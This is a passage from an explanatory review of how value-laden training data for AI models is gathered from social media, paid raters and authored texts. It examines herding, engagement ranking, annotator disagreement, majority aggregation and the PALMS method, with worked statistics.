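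A value profile doesn't show which side a forum is on. r/Feminism and r/MensRights oppose each other on many questions, but both had a strongly negative stance towards conformity, and universalism, benevolence and self-direction were highly relevant in both. Some results are also hard to believe. According to the classifier, r/monarchism discusses tradition often but has a negative stance towards it. Monarchists probably complain about people who neglect tradition, and the stance classifier labels those complaints as negative towards tradition itself.

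Within the United States, a state's subreddit reflects the people who live there to some extent. The relevance of tradition in the 50 states' subreddits correlated at 0.55 with how conservative each state was in surveys and at 0.63 with how religious it was. But residents who argued against tradition also raised these scores, because they measure relevance rather than support.

The relation disappeared when Borenstein and colleagues compared countries. They checked subreddits for 32 countries against questionnaire results on all ten values, and the average correlation was −0.03. They report that Havaldar and colleagues (2024) also found no correlation with surveys when they used word lists to measure values in geolocated tweets. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that Reddit users differ from survey respondents, or that people react to each other online in ways they don't when they fill in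 a questionnaire. They also machine-translated many posts into English, and translation errors would pull a real correlation towards zero. The result doesn't rule out a relation, but a developer has no good reason to treat a country's subreddit as a sample of its people's values.

### How early votes affect later ones

People usually see a comment's score before they vote on it. *Social Influence Bias*, a 2013 study by Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor, used a randomised experiment on a news site to test whether this changes their votes. Over five months, according to MIT News, the researchers manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments. Because chance decided which ratings were raised or lowered, any later difference in votes had to come from the manipulation and not from the quality of the comments.

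After a positive push, the next viewer was 32 percent more likely to rate the comment positively, and the comment's final rating was 25 percent higher on average. A negative push attracted some further negative votes, but other users corrected it with positive ones.

The effect also depended on the subject. Early positive ratings raised later ones in politics, in culture and society, and in business, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. It is unclear why business and economics differed. People argue about values in politics and in culture and society, so votes may be least independent on the subjects where a developer most wants to learn what people value.

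In a blog post about the experiment, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) describes the result as path dependence. Suppose two equally good replies to Dana appear at the same time, and the first reader happens to upvote one of them. The next reader is then more likely to upvote that reply too, and it may finish well ahead. SHP's timing rule doesn't correct for this if a later comment won because of a lucky first vote.

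AITA's official verdicts are especially vulnerable to this problem. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a bot labels each post after 18 hours with the verdict of the highest-scoring comment. If Dana's 60 defenders all upvoted the same funny reply, while the 140 people who faulted her split their votes among dozens of comments, her official verdict would be "not the asshole". Nguyen and colleagues used these labels as the posts' verdicts. Lourie and colleagues avoided the problem by counting the commenters on each side.

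### How seeing the crowd changes judgments

Commenters' judgments aren't independent, because many commenters have read the others first. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (September 2026), Chen, Shin and colleagues tested how much this matters. They took 135 dilemmas from AITA, with 54,827 of the forum's judgments, and had 2,159 people judge two dilemmas each. Participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating, saw some information about the forum's judgments, and then answered again. A control group chose topics for the dilemma instead of seeing that information.

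One group saw how the forum had split. Another saw how many commenters on each side had sounded certain, which the researchers estimated with a language model. A third group saw both. None saw any arguments. The researchers called a judgment weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident, and strengthened if they kept it and became more confident.

| Information shown | Weakened | Strengthened |
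|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| The split | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Certainty on each side | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The last column covers only the 1,924 answers in which the person's confidence could still rise.

People who learned that many others disagreed with them were more likely to weaken their opinions and less likely to strengthen them. If the same happens on AITA, the visible majority will grow larger than the majority in private, and the label distribution for Dana's thread will exaggerate how many readers faulted her. But people in the minority weakened their opinions less often when their own side sounded at least as certain as the majority.

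The size of the effect on Reddit could be quite different. Commenters there see arguments, jokes and scores rather than a percentage, and those who feel outnumbered may not comment. Chen and colleagues also chose dilemmas that were more controversial than is usual on AITA. Still, the experiment casts further doubt on any method that treats a thread's verdicts as independent, as Lourie and colleagues do when they estimate the best possible score.

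### What ranking puts in front of people

On X, most of what people see, like and repost depends on an algorithm that predicts what they will engage with. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts the algorithm selected, on what was then Twitter, with what users said they wanted.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 users, who installed a browser extension. For each user, it collected the first ten tweets in the ranked timeline, hiding them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, to show what the user would have seen without the ranking. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, judging what the author felt, what the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

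The table expresses the differences between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

| Rating | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of those opponents | −0.17 |
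| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranking raised anger considerably, while users were barely more satisfied overall and liked the political selection less. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. Someone who inferred users' values from their engagement would therefore conclude that they want angry political tweets, which contradicts what users said.

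Asking people what they want only partly fixes the distortion. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference, and the top ten were less angry and less partisan. This was almost entirely because users had rejected tweets from the other political side and attacks on their own side; attacks on their opponents were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in stated preference in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without increasing the share of tweets from the user's own side. Half of each user's tweets had already been selected for engagement, so a platform choosing from millions of tweets, rather than twenty, might get better results.

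A developer who downloads every public post partly avoids the distortion from ranking. But likes and reposts still come from people who saw the ranked selection, so selecting posts by a minimum number of likes brings the distortion back. People may also learn to write the kinds of posts that the ranking promotes. In that case, the chronological tweets were already angrier than they would have been without the ranking, and Milli and colleagues would have underestimated its long-term effect.

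The study's sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and it covered the ranking at only one point in time, so the exact figures may not hold for X in 2026.

### What filters keep

Developers and researchers rarely use everything they collect. Nguyen and colleagues removed administrative posts, very short posts and posts with fewer than 10 comments, which reduced their AITA set from 148,691 posts to 108,307. They describe the posts with few comments as generally of lower quality, but such a filter also removes conflicts that didn't interest the forum.

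Borenstein and colleagues kept only posts and comments with at least ten words and ten upvotes. A member of r/vegan who defends eating eggs may struggle to get ten upvotes there, so the data reflect what each community approves of more than what all its members think. The differences between members of different forums could well be smaller than those measured.

Other filters select for language. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rate how comprehensible posts from X were before annotation, based on criteria including readability, coherence and how much outside context a reader would need. Filtering on these ratings removed 37 percent of 142,652 posts. This was sensible, since annotators can't judge a post they don't understand, but it probably removed a larger share of the posts that depend on a group's own slang or shared references, because outsiders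 find them harder to follow.

In the doctoral thesis *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, Borenstein (2024) argues that researchers who treat African American Vernacular English as noise and standardise it can erase cultural meaning. Nonstandard spelling or grammar may be how a community normally writes.

Developers still filter large training corpora in ways that could have this effect. Olmo 3's quality classifier, for example, gives higher scores to pages that resemble chatbot-style text or Reddit explanations, so it could give a low score to a thoughtful moral argument written in a dialect that is rare in its training examples.

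### Why readers see different values in the same post

Epstein and colleagues tested how far people agree when they label the values in social media posts. They gathered posts from the feeds of 281 X users in the United States and recruited 1,079 other Americans to rate 30 posts each, which produced 32,370 annotations on 5,211 posts. The annotators rated each post from 0 to 6 on 19 values from a later version of Schwartz's theory, which splits some of the original ten. They first had to complete a short training and pass a test on what the values mean.

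In one post, someone pointed out that not every disability is visible. All the annotators agreed that the post strongly expressed concern for everyone's welfare and did not express tradition. But some took it as a reminder to be humble when judging strangers, while others saw little humility in it.

Agreement was low overall. For a typical post, two people's rankings of the 19 values correlated at 0.201, and one person's ranking correlated at 0.260 with the average of everyone else's. Epstein and colleagues warn that this measure understates agreement. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero, and a small change in one rating can move a value past many others in the ranking. The measure also leaves out posts that two people rated zero for every value, even though they agreed perfectly.

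Some of the disagreement was systematic. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly annotators held the value predicted how likely they were to see it in a post. Republican annotators were more likely than others to see humility, hedonism and independent action. A label such as "expresses humility" therefore depends partly on who gave it.

The researchers then tried to predict how each person would read a post. Without further training, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.165, lower than people's agreement with each other. Training on the 600 posts with the most agreement raised the model's score to 0.294, and adding each annotator's answers to 25 calibration questions raised it to 0.334. The last gain suggests that people differ in stable ways and not just through carelessness, because otherwise their answers to one set of questions would not help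 predict their ratings of other posts. It also suggests that classifiers with one correct answer per post, such as those Borenstein and colleagues used, have learned one group's reading.

### Does volume average the errors out?

A defender of social network data could reply that these are all small distortions in an enormous dataset, and that with millions of posts they should cancel out. This is true of random errors. Suppose a developer wants to know what share p of the general public would blame Dana, but can only observe commenters, of whom a share q would blame her. If n of them comment independently, the expected squared error is:

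(q − p)² + q(1 − q)/n

The second term comes from chance, and shrinks as n grows. The first comes from who comments, and n does not appear in it.

Suppose half the public would blame Dana, but 70 percent of the people who comment on AITA would. Estimating the public's view from 200 comments gives a typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) of 20.3 percentage points, and using 20,000 comments only reduces it to 20.0. A random sample of seven people from the public would have a slightly smaller typical error, 18.9 points. If the gap between commenters and the public were only 5 points, a random sample would need about 100 people to match an unlimited number of comments. The usefulness of a large number of comments therefore depends heavily on the size of the gap, which the developer usually doesn't know.

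Herding weakens even the second term. If any two judgments in a thread have a correlation of ρ, then n of them contain as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.05, the 200 judgments on Dana's thread carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and further comments on the thread could never raise that number above 20. Collecting new threads helps more, because a chance first vote may favour Dana in one thread and count against someone like her in the next.

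But herding also biases every thread in the same direction. In Muchnik's experiment, the effect of artificial upvotes lasted while that of artificial downvotes did not, so herding raises scores on average. If doubters are persuaded by seeing what the majority thinks, collecting more threads will only make the developer more confident in a distorted split.

The other errors respond to volume in different ways:

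| Source of error | Effect of more data of the same kind |
|---|---|
| Few judgments on each case | Shrinks |
| Which comment got a lucky first vote | Shrinks with more threads |
| Who uses the platform and who posts | Stays |
| Subjects that people don't bring to the forum | Stays |
| Ranking that favours anger | Stays |
| Filters that remove a dialect or unpopular views | Stays |
| An annotator's slips in labelling values | Shrinks with more annotators |
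| Annotators' own values affecting what they see | Moves towards the average of whoever annotates |

A huge archive can contain plenty of text even from groups that are rare on the platform. If people over 65 wrote only 2 percent of ten million comments, that would still be 200,000 comments, and a developer could give them more weight. To do so, the developer would have to know who wrote them and assume that the older people who post resemble those who don't.

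Rebalancing by community is easier, since every Reddit comment belongs to a named forum. Borenstein and colleagues took at most 1,000 texts from each subreddit, which stopped the largest forums from dominating their comparison. In a training corpus, the same cap would give a forum with 5,000 subscribers as much weight as one with several million. The corpus would contain a wider range of values, but it would be no closer to a sample of the public.

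## How are values collected from people who are asked for them?

A researcher who wants to know what the public thinks of Dana's conduct can recruit a sample of people and ask them. They can answer without seeing anyone else's opinion, and the researcher can record each person's age and country. But she also has to make choices that a forum leaves to its users. She decides whom to recruit, which prompts (the questions or requests put to a chatbot) to use, which replies to show, what instructions to give, whether to ask for a rating, a comparison or a principle, and how to combine the answers.

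Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, which Bai, Jones and colleagues released in 2022, was the early standard for this kind of work. Crowdworkers chose between two chatbot replies at a time, asking for help in one part of the data and trying to provoke harmful answers in the other. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) count 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, or nearly 1,500 each on average. All are in English, only one person judged each prompt, and the published data doesn't show who made which choice. If two similar pairs have opposite labels, a developer can't tell whether two annotators disagreed or one was inconsistent.

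### Who is asked

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. The British and American samples roughly matched each country's census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere the researchers ran 33 national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate. Participants filled in a survey and then had a total of 8,011 conversations with chatbots from a pool of 21. The sample still leans White, Western and educated.

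The researchers used these profiles to test how much the choice of raters matters. They drew small groups from the American sample, let each group pick its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Larger groups mostly made better choices. Groups of 100 men chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by 100 people drawn from everyone. Groups of 100 white participants chose models that suited the whole sample slightly better on average than those chosen by mixed groups, but suited non-white participants less well.

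Even the most popular model left many people unsatisfied. Only 45 percent of Americans would pick its reply if they saw it next to three others.

Model rankings also changed with the raters' region. One Llama model fell seven places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places when they counted only those in Africa. Some of these shifts may be chance, since rankings based on 100 people were very noisy.

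Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to test whether differences between groups of raters persist after training (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, AAAI 2026). Each participant rated five chatbot replies on five qualities, with the replies drawn from a shared pool of responses to gender-related prompts. Men rated the replies as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent higher on that quality than White participants did. These figures come from a regression on ordered categories, so they presumably describe changes in odds rather than points on the scale.

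The researchers then trained seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic replies than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were higher for models trained on ratings from liberals than from conservatives, and from White participants than from Black participants. The differences were about 3 to 5 percentage points.

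The second result seems odd at first, because conservative and Black raters had seen more emotional awareness in the replies. One possible reason is that ratings change the model less when the rater already finds most replies sensitive. Another is that the scores came from GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings of emotional awareness may be closer to those of some groups than others. It agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, but the experts' standard isn't neutral either.

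People within each of these groups often disagreed. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The "conservative feedback" used to train a model therefore includes many conflicting judgments from conservatives.

### What they are asked about

The instructions participants receive determine which values they can express. Kirk and colleagues asked each PRISM participant for two conversations on any topic, two on something that mattered to their values, and two on something controversial in their community. The free conversations were more often about recipes, travel and popular culture. The conversations about values were often about relationships, religion or looking for work, and the controversial ones were often about abortion, gender or the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians.

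The type of conversation also affected which models did well. Zephyr, a small open model, ranked highly in controversial conversations but poorly in free ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. A developer who collected only everyday requests would have preferred a different model than a developer who collected controversial conversations.

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited three popular training datasets for the values in them. They derived seven categories from the literature on ethics and human values and labelled 6,501 texts from the helpful-and-harmless data by hand. They then trained a small language model on those labels and used it to classify the rest. People checked 500 of the model's labels and found 84 percent correct.

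The other two datasets were WebGPT Comparisons, which OpenAI made to train a model that answers questions by searching the web, and a version of Alpaca with answers written by GPT-4. The table gives the shares of the two most common categories and the rarest one.

| Value | Helpful-and-harmless, preferred replies | WebGPT | Alpaca with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.8% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
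| Information seeking | 31.7% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.8% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on this data will handle questions of justice badly, especially in fields such as medicine or law enforcement. The concern is reasonable for the second and third datasets, which contain almost no such examples. But in the helpful-and-harmless data, 1.8 percent is still about 3,000 comparisons.

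The audit's results probably reflect the subjects of the conversations more than the annotators' choices. In a typical "information seeking" example, someone asks where to get a flu vaccination, which is a request rather than a moral position. The preferred and rejected replies in the helpful-and-harmless data also had almost identical shares of wisdom and knowledge (33.84 and 33.71 percent) and the same share of justice and rights (1.76 percent).

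The method may explain part of this. The classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each text. If it cut off the end, as is usual, that left roughly the first hundred words. The two texts in a pair differ only in the final reply, so in longer conversations the classifier would have received the same words for both.

The hand labelling found some bad choices. In one, someone asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the reply marked as better suggested changing the definition of "woman". A few such errors matter more in a category with 3,000 examples than in one with 50,000.

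### Which replies they can choose from

A rater can only choose among the replies on the screen. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model produces four secular replies, a rater who wanted a religious one still picks from those four, and the data records a preference for the reply they picked.

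To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts and prepared four replies to each: a language model's default reply, two selected to express opposite values, and one selected to be balanced. Each person chose a favourite reply for 20 prompts.

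Most of the prompts tested one of two dimensions from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the second from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. People in all five countries were spread widely across both dimensions. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their replies fell on the secular and self-expression side, in a region that contained only 41 percent of people's scores.

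The survey probably exaggerates how far people differ. Each person saw about 14 prompts on these two dimensions, or about 7 on each if the prompts were evenly divided. With so few prompts, someone who chose at random would often score far from the middle. But chance can't explain why the models all leaned the same way.

Developers usually get candidate replies by having a model answer the same prompt several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. On average, 15 percent of sets of four such replies included a traditional one, and 30 percent included a survival-oriented one. More randomness didn't reliably help, because a model can vary its wording without changing the values it expresses. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for four replies at once that "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60 and 53 percent. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because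 including one type of reply makes another of the same type less likely.

They then tested whether the extra variety made values easier to learn. For each PRISM prompt, they had GPT-4o choose the reply closest to a given value, such as tradition, from a set of replies. Models fine-tuned on choices among ordinary replies barely moved towards that value, even when the replies came from 21 different models. When models were trained on the more varied replies instead, GPT-4o judged them closer to the value than the original model about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The choices came from GPT-4o rather than human raters, so the experiment shows that a consistent preference is hard to learn without contrasting options. Real people's preferences are less consistent and might be harder to learn even when the options contrast.

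Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues built with this method, is larger than its predecessors and covers five languages:

| | Helpful-and-harmless | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Choices linked to annotators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Typical comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
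| Judges per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Annotators also explained 44 percent of their choices in their own words. But the options still come from a language model, which determines the range of values they cover. Any view the model doesn't generate will be missing from the data, no matter how carefully the researchers recruit annotators.

### How the question is put

Instructions can settle a value question before anyone answers, for example through a guideline against judging Dana's character. PRISM did not define a good reply. Ali and colleagues defined each quality, such as toxicity, but let participants judge how strongly a reply showed it.

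Asking people to compare replies is quick, but it records "slightly better" and "far better" in the same way. PRISM participants instead rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The computer stored a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that people wouldn't try to match earlier scores. A developer can turn such ratings into rankings, but not the reverse. But people use sliders differently, so two people who like a reply equally may give it 70 and 90.

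Ali and colleagues tested whether finer rating scales help in training. Training on five-point toxicity ratings reduced models' toxicity by 0.242 on the study's measure, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for yes-or-no ratings. The yes-or-no version left out every neutral answer, so its smaller reduction may be partly due to having less data.

People may also answer an abstract question differently from a concrete one. PRISM participants first said how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, then explained why they had preferred particular replies. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two sets of answers. They suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task could explain this, so the weak correlations may not mean that people don't know what they value.

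### Asking for principles

Researchers can also ask people directly what the rules should be. The PRISM survey asked participants to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI should always behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed all 1,500 answers. One researcher coded each answer for the values the participant requested or rejected, and a second independently coded a tenth of them. Their agreement was moderate, so the paper's percentages are approximate.

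Forty-nine percent of respondents asked for truthfulness, while less than a quarter asked for each of the other values. But people meant different things by truth. Some wanted statements backed by expert consensus, others wanted all sides presented so they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular claims that they thought political correctness had suppressed. An assistant that cites the expert consensus on a vaccine satisfies the first group but may look biased to the third.

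Other requests conflicted. Of the 15 percent who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57 percent wanted it to, 33 percent didn't, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Of the 11 percent who mentioned restrictions on what an AI may say, 65 percent wanted them and 23 percent rejected them. Many answers also had conditions, such as that the AI should avoid abusive language unless the user asks for it, although the survey question had invited people to distinguish between contexts. A comparison between two replies can't easily capture such conditions.

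Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that a single reward model is unlikely to capture preferences this varied, but they didn't train one to test this. The answers were short and spontaneous, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. They did find evidence that people's choices can differ from their principles. In a sample of 50 PRISM conversations, 12 contained factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error. Twice, the participant had picked the reply with the most errors. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to score those replies higher, even if the participants had asked for the truth in the survey.

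Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, trained a model on principles chosen by members of the public. About 1,000 American adults voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. The researchers kept statements with broad support across groups of people who tended to vote differently, and edited them into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to judge replies during training. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on a constitution written by Anthropic, and did about as well on language and mathematics. The rule for keeping statements is decisive because it excludes any principle that half the public strongly supports and half strongly opposes, so the constitution leaves out some of the questions people care about most. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also point out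 that only people in the United States took part.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to capture values in more detail than slogans do by building a "moral graph". A chatbot interviewed each participant about a hard case, such as how an AI should advise someone considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to in making a good choice, then summarised the answer as a value. Participants then compared pairs of values and said whether moving from one to the other would make a person wiser in that situation. Each value is a point in the graph, and arrows lead to the values that participants judged wiser.

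For Dana, one value might be "keep every promise" and another "notice what the other person was relying on you for". If many participants think someone who moved from the first to the second would have grown wiser, the graph has an arrow between them, and the second value gains influence even if few people mentioned it at first. In a trial with 500 Americans, 89 percent thought the final graph was fair, including people whose own value hadn't ranked highest. The trial tested the collection of values, so how a model trained on such a graph would behave is still unknown. The interviewing chatbot also words the values, so it could steer people towards its own phrasing.

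OpenAI starts from a text it has already written, its Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Spec. It reports that they largely agreed, and that it made changes in response to the disagreements. OpenAI has since written, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, that it is investing in this kind of public feedback. This process lets the public help amend the rules, but OpenAI writes the first draft and decides which objections lead to a change. Agreement with a draft is also weaker evidence of people's values than it sounds, since people may accept a rule they would never have proposed.

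### What a reward model learns from the answers

Collecting a judgment doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a small open reward model, one trained with the helpful-and-harmless data and one without it. The version trained with the data scored the annotators' preferred reply higher in 74 percent of pairs, compared with 57 percent for the other version.

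In the remaining 26 percent, the trained model preferred the reply that the annotator had rejected. It had already been wrong on most of these pairs before training, but 8 percent of all pairs were ones that the earlier version had ranked correctly. (The paper's abstract ties the 26 percent to pairs where a separate model also disagreed with the annotators, but the detailed results show that it is a share of the whole dataset.)

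The separate model was GPT-4 Turbo, which labelled each reply as helpful or not and harmless or not. In 73 percent of pairs, it gave both replies the same labels. When its labels favoured one reply, it agreed with the annotators on 86 percent of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34 percent of those the reward model ranked incorrectly both times. The two models therefore often disagreed with the annotators on the same pairs.

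Revel and colleagues think confusing examples in the data are partly to blame. When they checked the data by hand, they found many pairs whose two options were hard to tell apart. The annotators may also have made mistakes, or both models may have learned standards of helpfulness in earlier training that differ from the annotators'. Since only one person judged each pair, the data can't show which of these explanations are right.

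Training taught the reward model something about harm. With other features held constant, the harmless label lowered a reply's score by 0.85 before training and raised it by 2.09 afterward. But the model remained sensitive to tone. When the researchers had another model reword 1 percent of the pairs without changing their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the annotators on those pairs fell from 74 to 71 percent.

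A reward model that scores replies the same way for everyone cannot match every choice when annotators differ. If 70 percent of them prefer one kind of reply and 30 percent prefer another, the model must contradict at least 30 percent of their individual choices. A mismatch figure like 26 percent may therefore include minority preferences as well as errors.

### How a majority can erase a minority

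Suppose 100 people each read 1,000 stories like Dana's, with two replies to each story. One reply says plainly who was in the wrong. The other avoids blame and suggests how to make amends. Seventy people always prefer the verdict, and thirty always prefer the advice.

If the developer keeps the majority's choice for each story, all 1,000 labels favour the plain verdict. The thirty people made 30,000 consistent choices, and none of them remains in the data. If five randomly chosen people judge each story instead, the practical advice wins only when at least three of them belong to the minority:

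P(minority wins) = 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

About 163 of the 1,000 labels then favour practical advice, little more than half the minority's share of the people.

Now suppose that there is no such minority. Everyone prefers the plain verdict in 700 stories and the practical advice in 300, and people differ at random in which stories those are. The votes on each story again divide roughly 70 to 30, and the majority labels are the same. But a model trained on them will treat people very differently in the two cases:

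| | Fixed minority | No fixed minority |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels for the plain verdict | All | Practically all |
| People who get the reply they prefer every time | 70 | 0 |
| People who never get it | 30 | 0 |
| People who get it in 70% of stories | 0 | 100 |

A developer can tell these cases apart only by following the same people across many stories. This is possible with PRISM and Community Alignment, but not with the published helpful-and-harmless data.

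Keeping every individual choice is not enough to protect the minority. With the usual reward-model formula, choices divided 70 to 30 produce a score gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, between the two kinds of reply. When the assistant then trains on these scores, the best possible trade-off gives the following, where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour:

new odds of a plain verdict = old odds × exp(0.85/λ)

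If the assistant began by giving each kind of reply half the time, it gives plain verdicts 70 percent of the time with λ = 1 and 99.98 percent with λ = 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the assistant almost never gives the reply the minority prefers, even though the reward model recorded the minority's share correctly.

### Ways to preserve the minority's answers

The simplest remedy is to give some people's answers more weight, which works well when the sample doesn't match the population. If two groups each make up half the population but supply 90 and 10 of the 100 raters, the developer can count each answer from the second group nine times as heavily. This makes the results less precise, because so much then depends on ten people. The weighted sample is about as informative as 36 people chosen in the right proportions.

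Weighting can't resolve a real conflict between groups that are already sampled in the right proportions. If the developer counts each of the thirty people who want practical advice 2.5 times, they outvote the other seventy by 75 to 70. The model then learns to give practical advice every time, even to the seventy who want something else.

A developer could instead train a separate model for each group. In the example, one model would give plain verdicts, the other practical advice, and all 100 people could get the reply they prefer. But each model learns from less data, and the developer has to maintain several models and find out which one each user wants. The groups also have to divide people by the reply they prefer. If men and women both split 70 to 30 over the two replies, a model for each will still learn to give plain verdicts. Models for individuals avoid that problem but need many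 answers from each person, which is one reason Community Alignment collected a median of 26 conversations per annotator, compared with 6 in PRISM.

The developer can also keep the label distribution, as Lourie and colleagues did with AITA verdicts. With recruited people, this means paying several judges for every prompt. A budget of 10,000 judgments covers 10,000 prompts with one judge each, or 1,000 prompts with ten. If 70 percent of people would choose a label, an estimate from ten judges would typically be off by about 14 percentage points, and reducing that error to 5 points would take 84 judges. Even Community Alignment has ten or more judges on only 2,582 prompts.

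There is some evidence that keeping disagreement helps in training. Ali and colleagues had about three ratings for each reply, and people disagreed on 85 percent of the replies. The researchers trained models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in five ways:

| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
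| One rating chosen for each reply | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But part of the advantage of keeping every rating must come from having more data, because it gives about three times as many examples as keeping one per reply, and requiring full agreement discards most replies. Comparing the average with the majority vote is fairer, since both can give one label per reply. The average did clearly better, perhaps because a single strong objection can lower an average but can't change a majority vote.

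The experiment measured toxicity, though, not whether the outvoted raters liked the resulting model better. A developer who keeps the 70/30 split must also decide how the assistant uses it. The assistant could give Dana a plain verdict seven times in ten, explain both views every time, or ask her which kind of reply she wants.

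## How is training data written to express chosen values, and how well does it work?

With authored data, the developer decides what an assistant should tell people like Dana before anyone writes the training text.

### PALMS and its eighty answers

OpenAI gave the first clear demonstration with GPT-3, its language model of 2020. Solaiman and Dennison, in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), describe seven steps:

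1. Choose topics. They picked eight sensitive categories, including "Human Characteristics and Behavior".
2. Describe the desired behaviour for each one. In that category, the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective.
3. Write prompts. They wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad topics such as history, science and government policy ("Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?"). Ten targeted categories where the model had done badly ("What makes a person beautiful?").
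4. Write the answers. A professional writer produced texts of 40 to 340 words, working from outlines for the ten targeted questions. The researchers checked the other seventy answers and changed them where necessary.
5. Fine-tune the model on the 80 texts.
6. Evaluate the result on new questions.
7. Repeat whichever steps need it. They went round once.

The whole dataset can't have exceeded about 27,000 words. Solaiman and Dennison used it to train models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They compared these with the original models and with control models fine-tuned on 100 neutral snippets from books and Wikipedia. The test had 40 questions, all on the sensitive categories. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the chosen position, without knowing which model had produced it. A separate program estimated how toxic a reader would find each answer.

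Training on the 80 texts significantly improved the ratings in every category, and larger models improved more. It also lowered toxicity, most clearly in the largest model. The control models were less toxic than the original models but more toxic than the models trained on the 80 texts. On most standard tests of ability, the largest model stayed within 1 percent of its original accuracy.

Some of the improvement may still have come from learning the question-and-answer format, because the 80 texts and the test questions all used it, while the control's snippets were plain prose. Eighty neutral answers would have made a better comparison. The raters also worked from a guide to the chosen positions, so their scores measure agreement with Solaiman and Dennison. That is the right way to test whether the method works, but it is little evidence of whether the positions are good.

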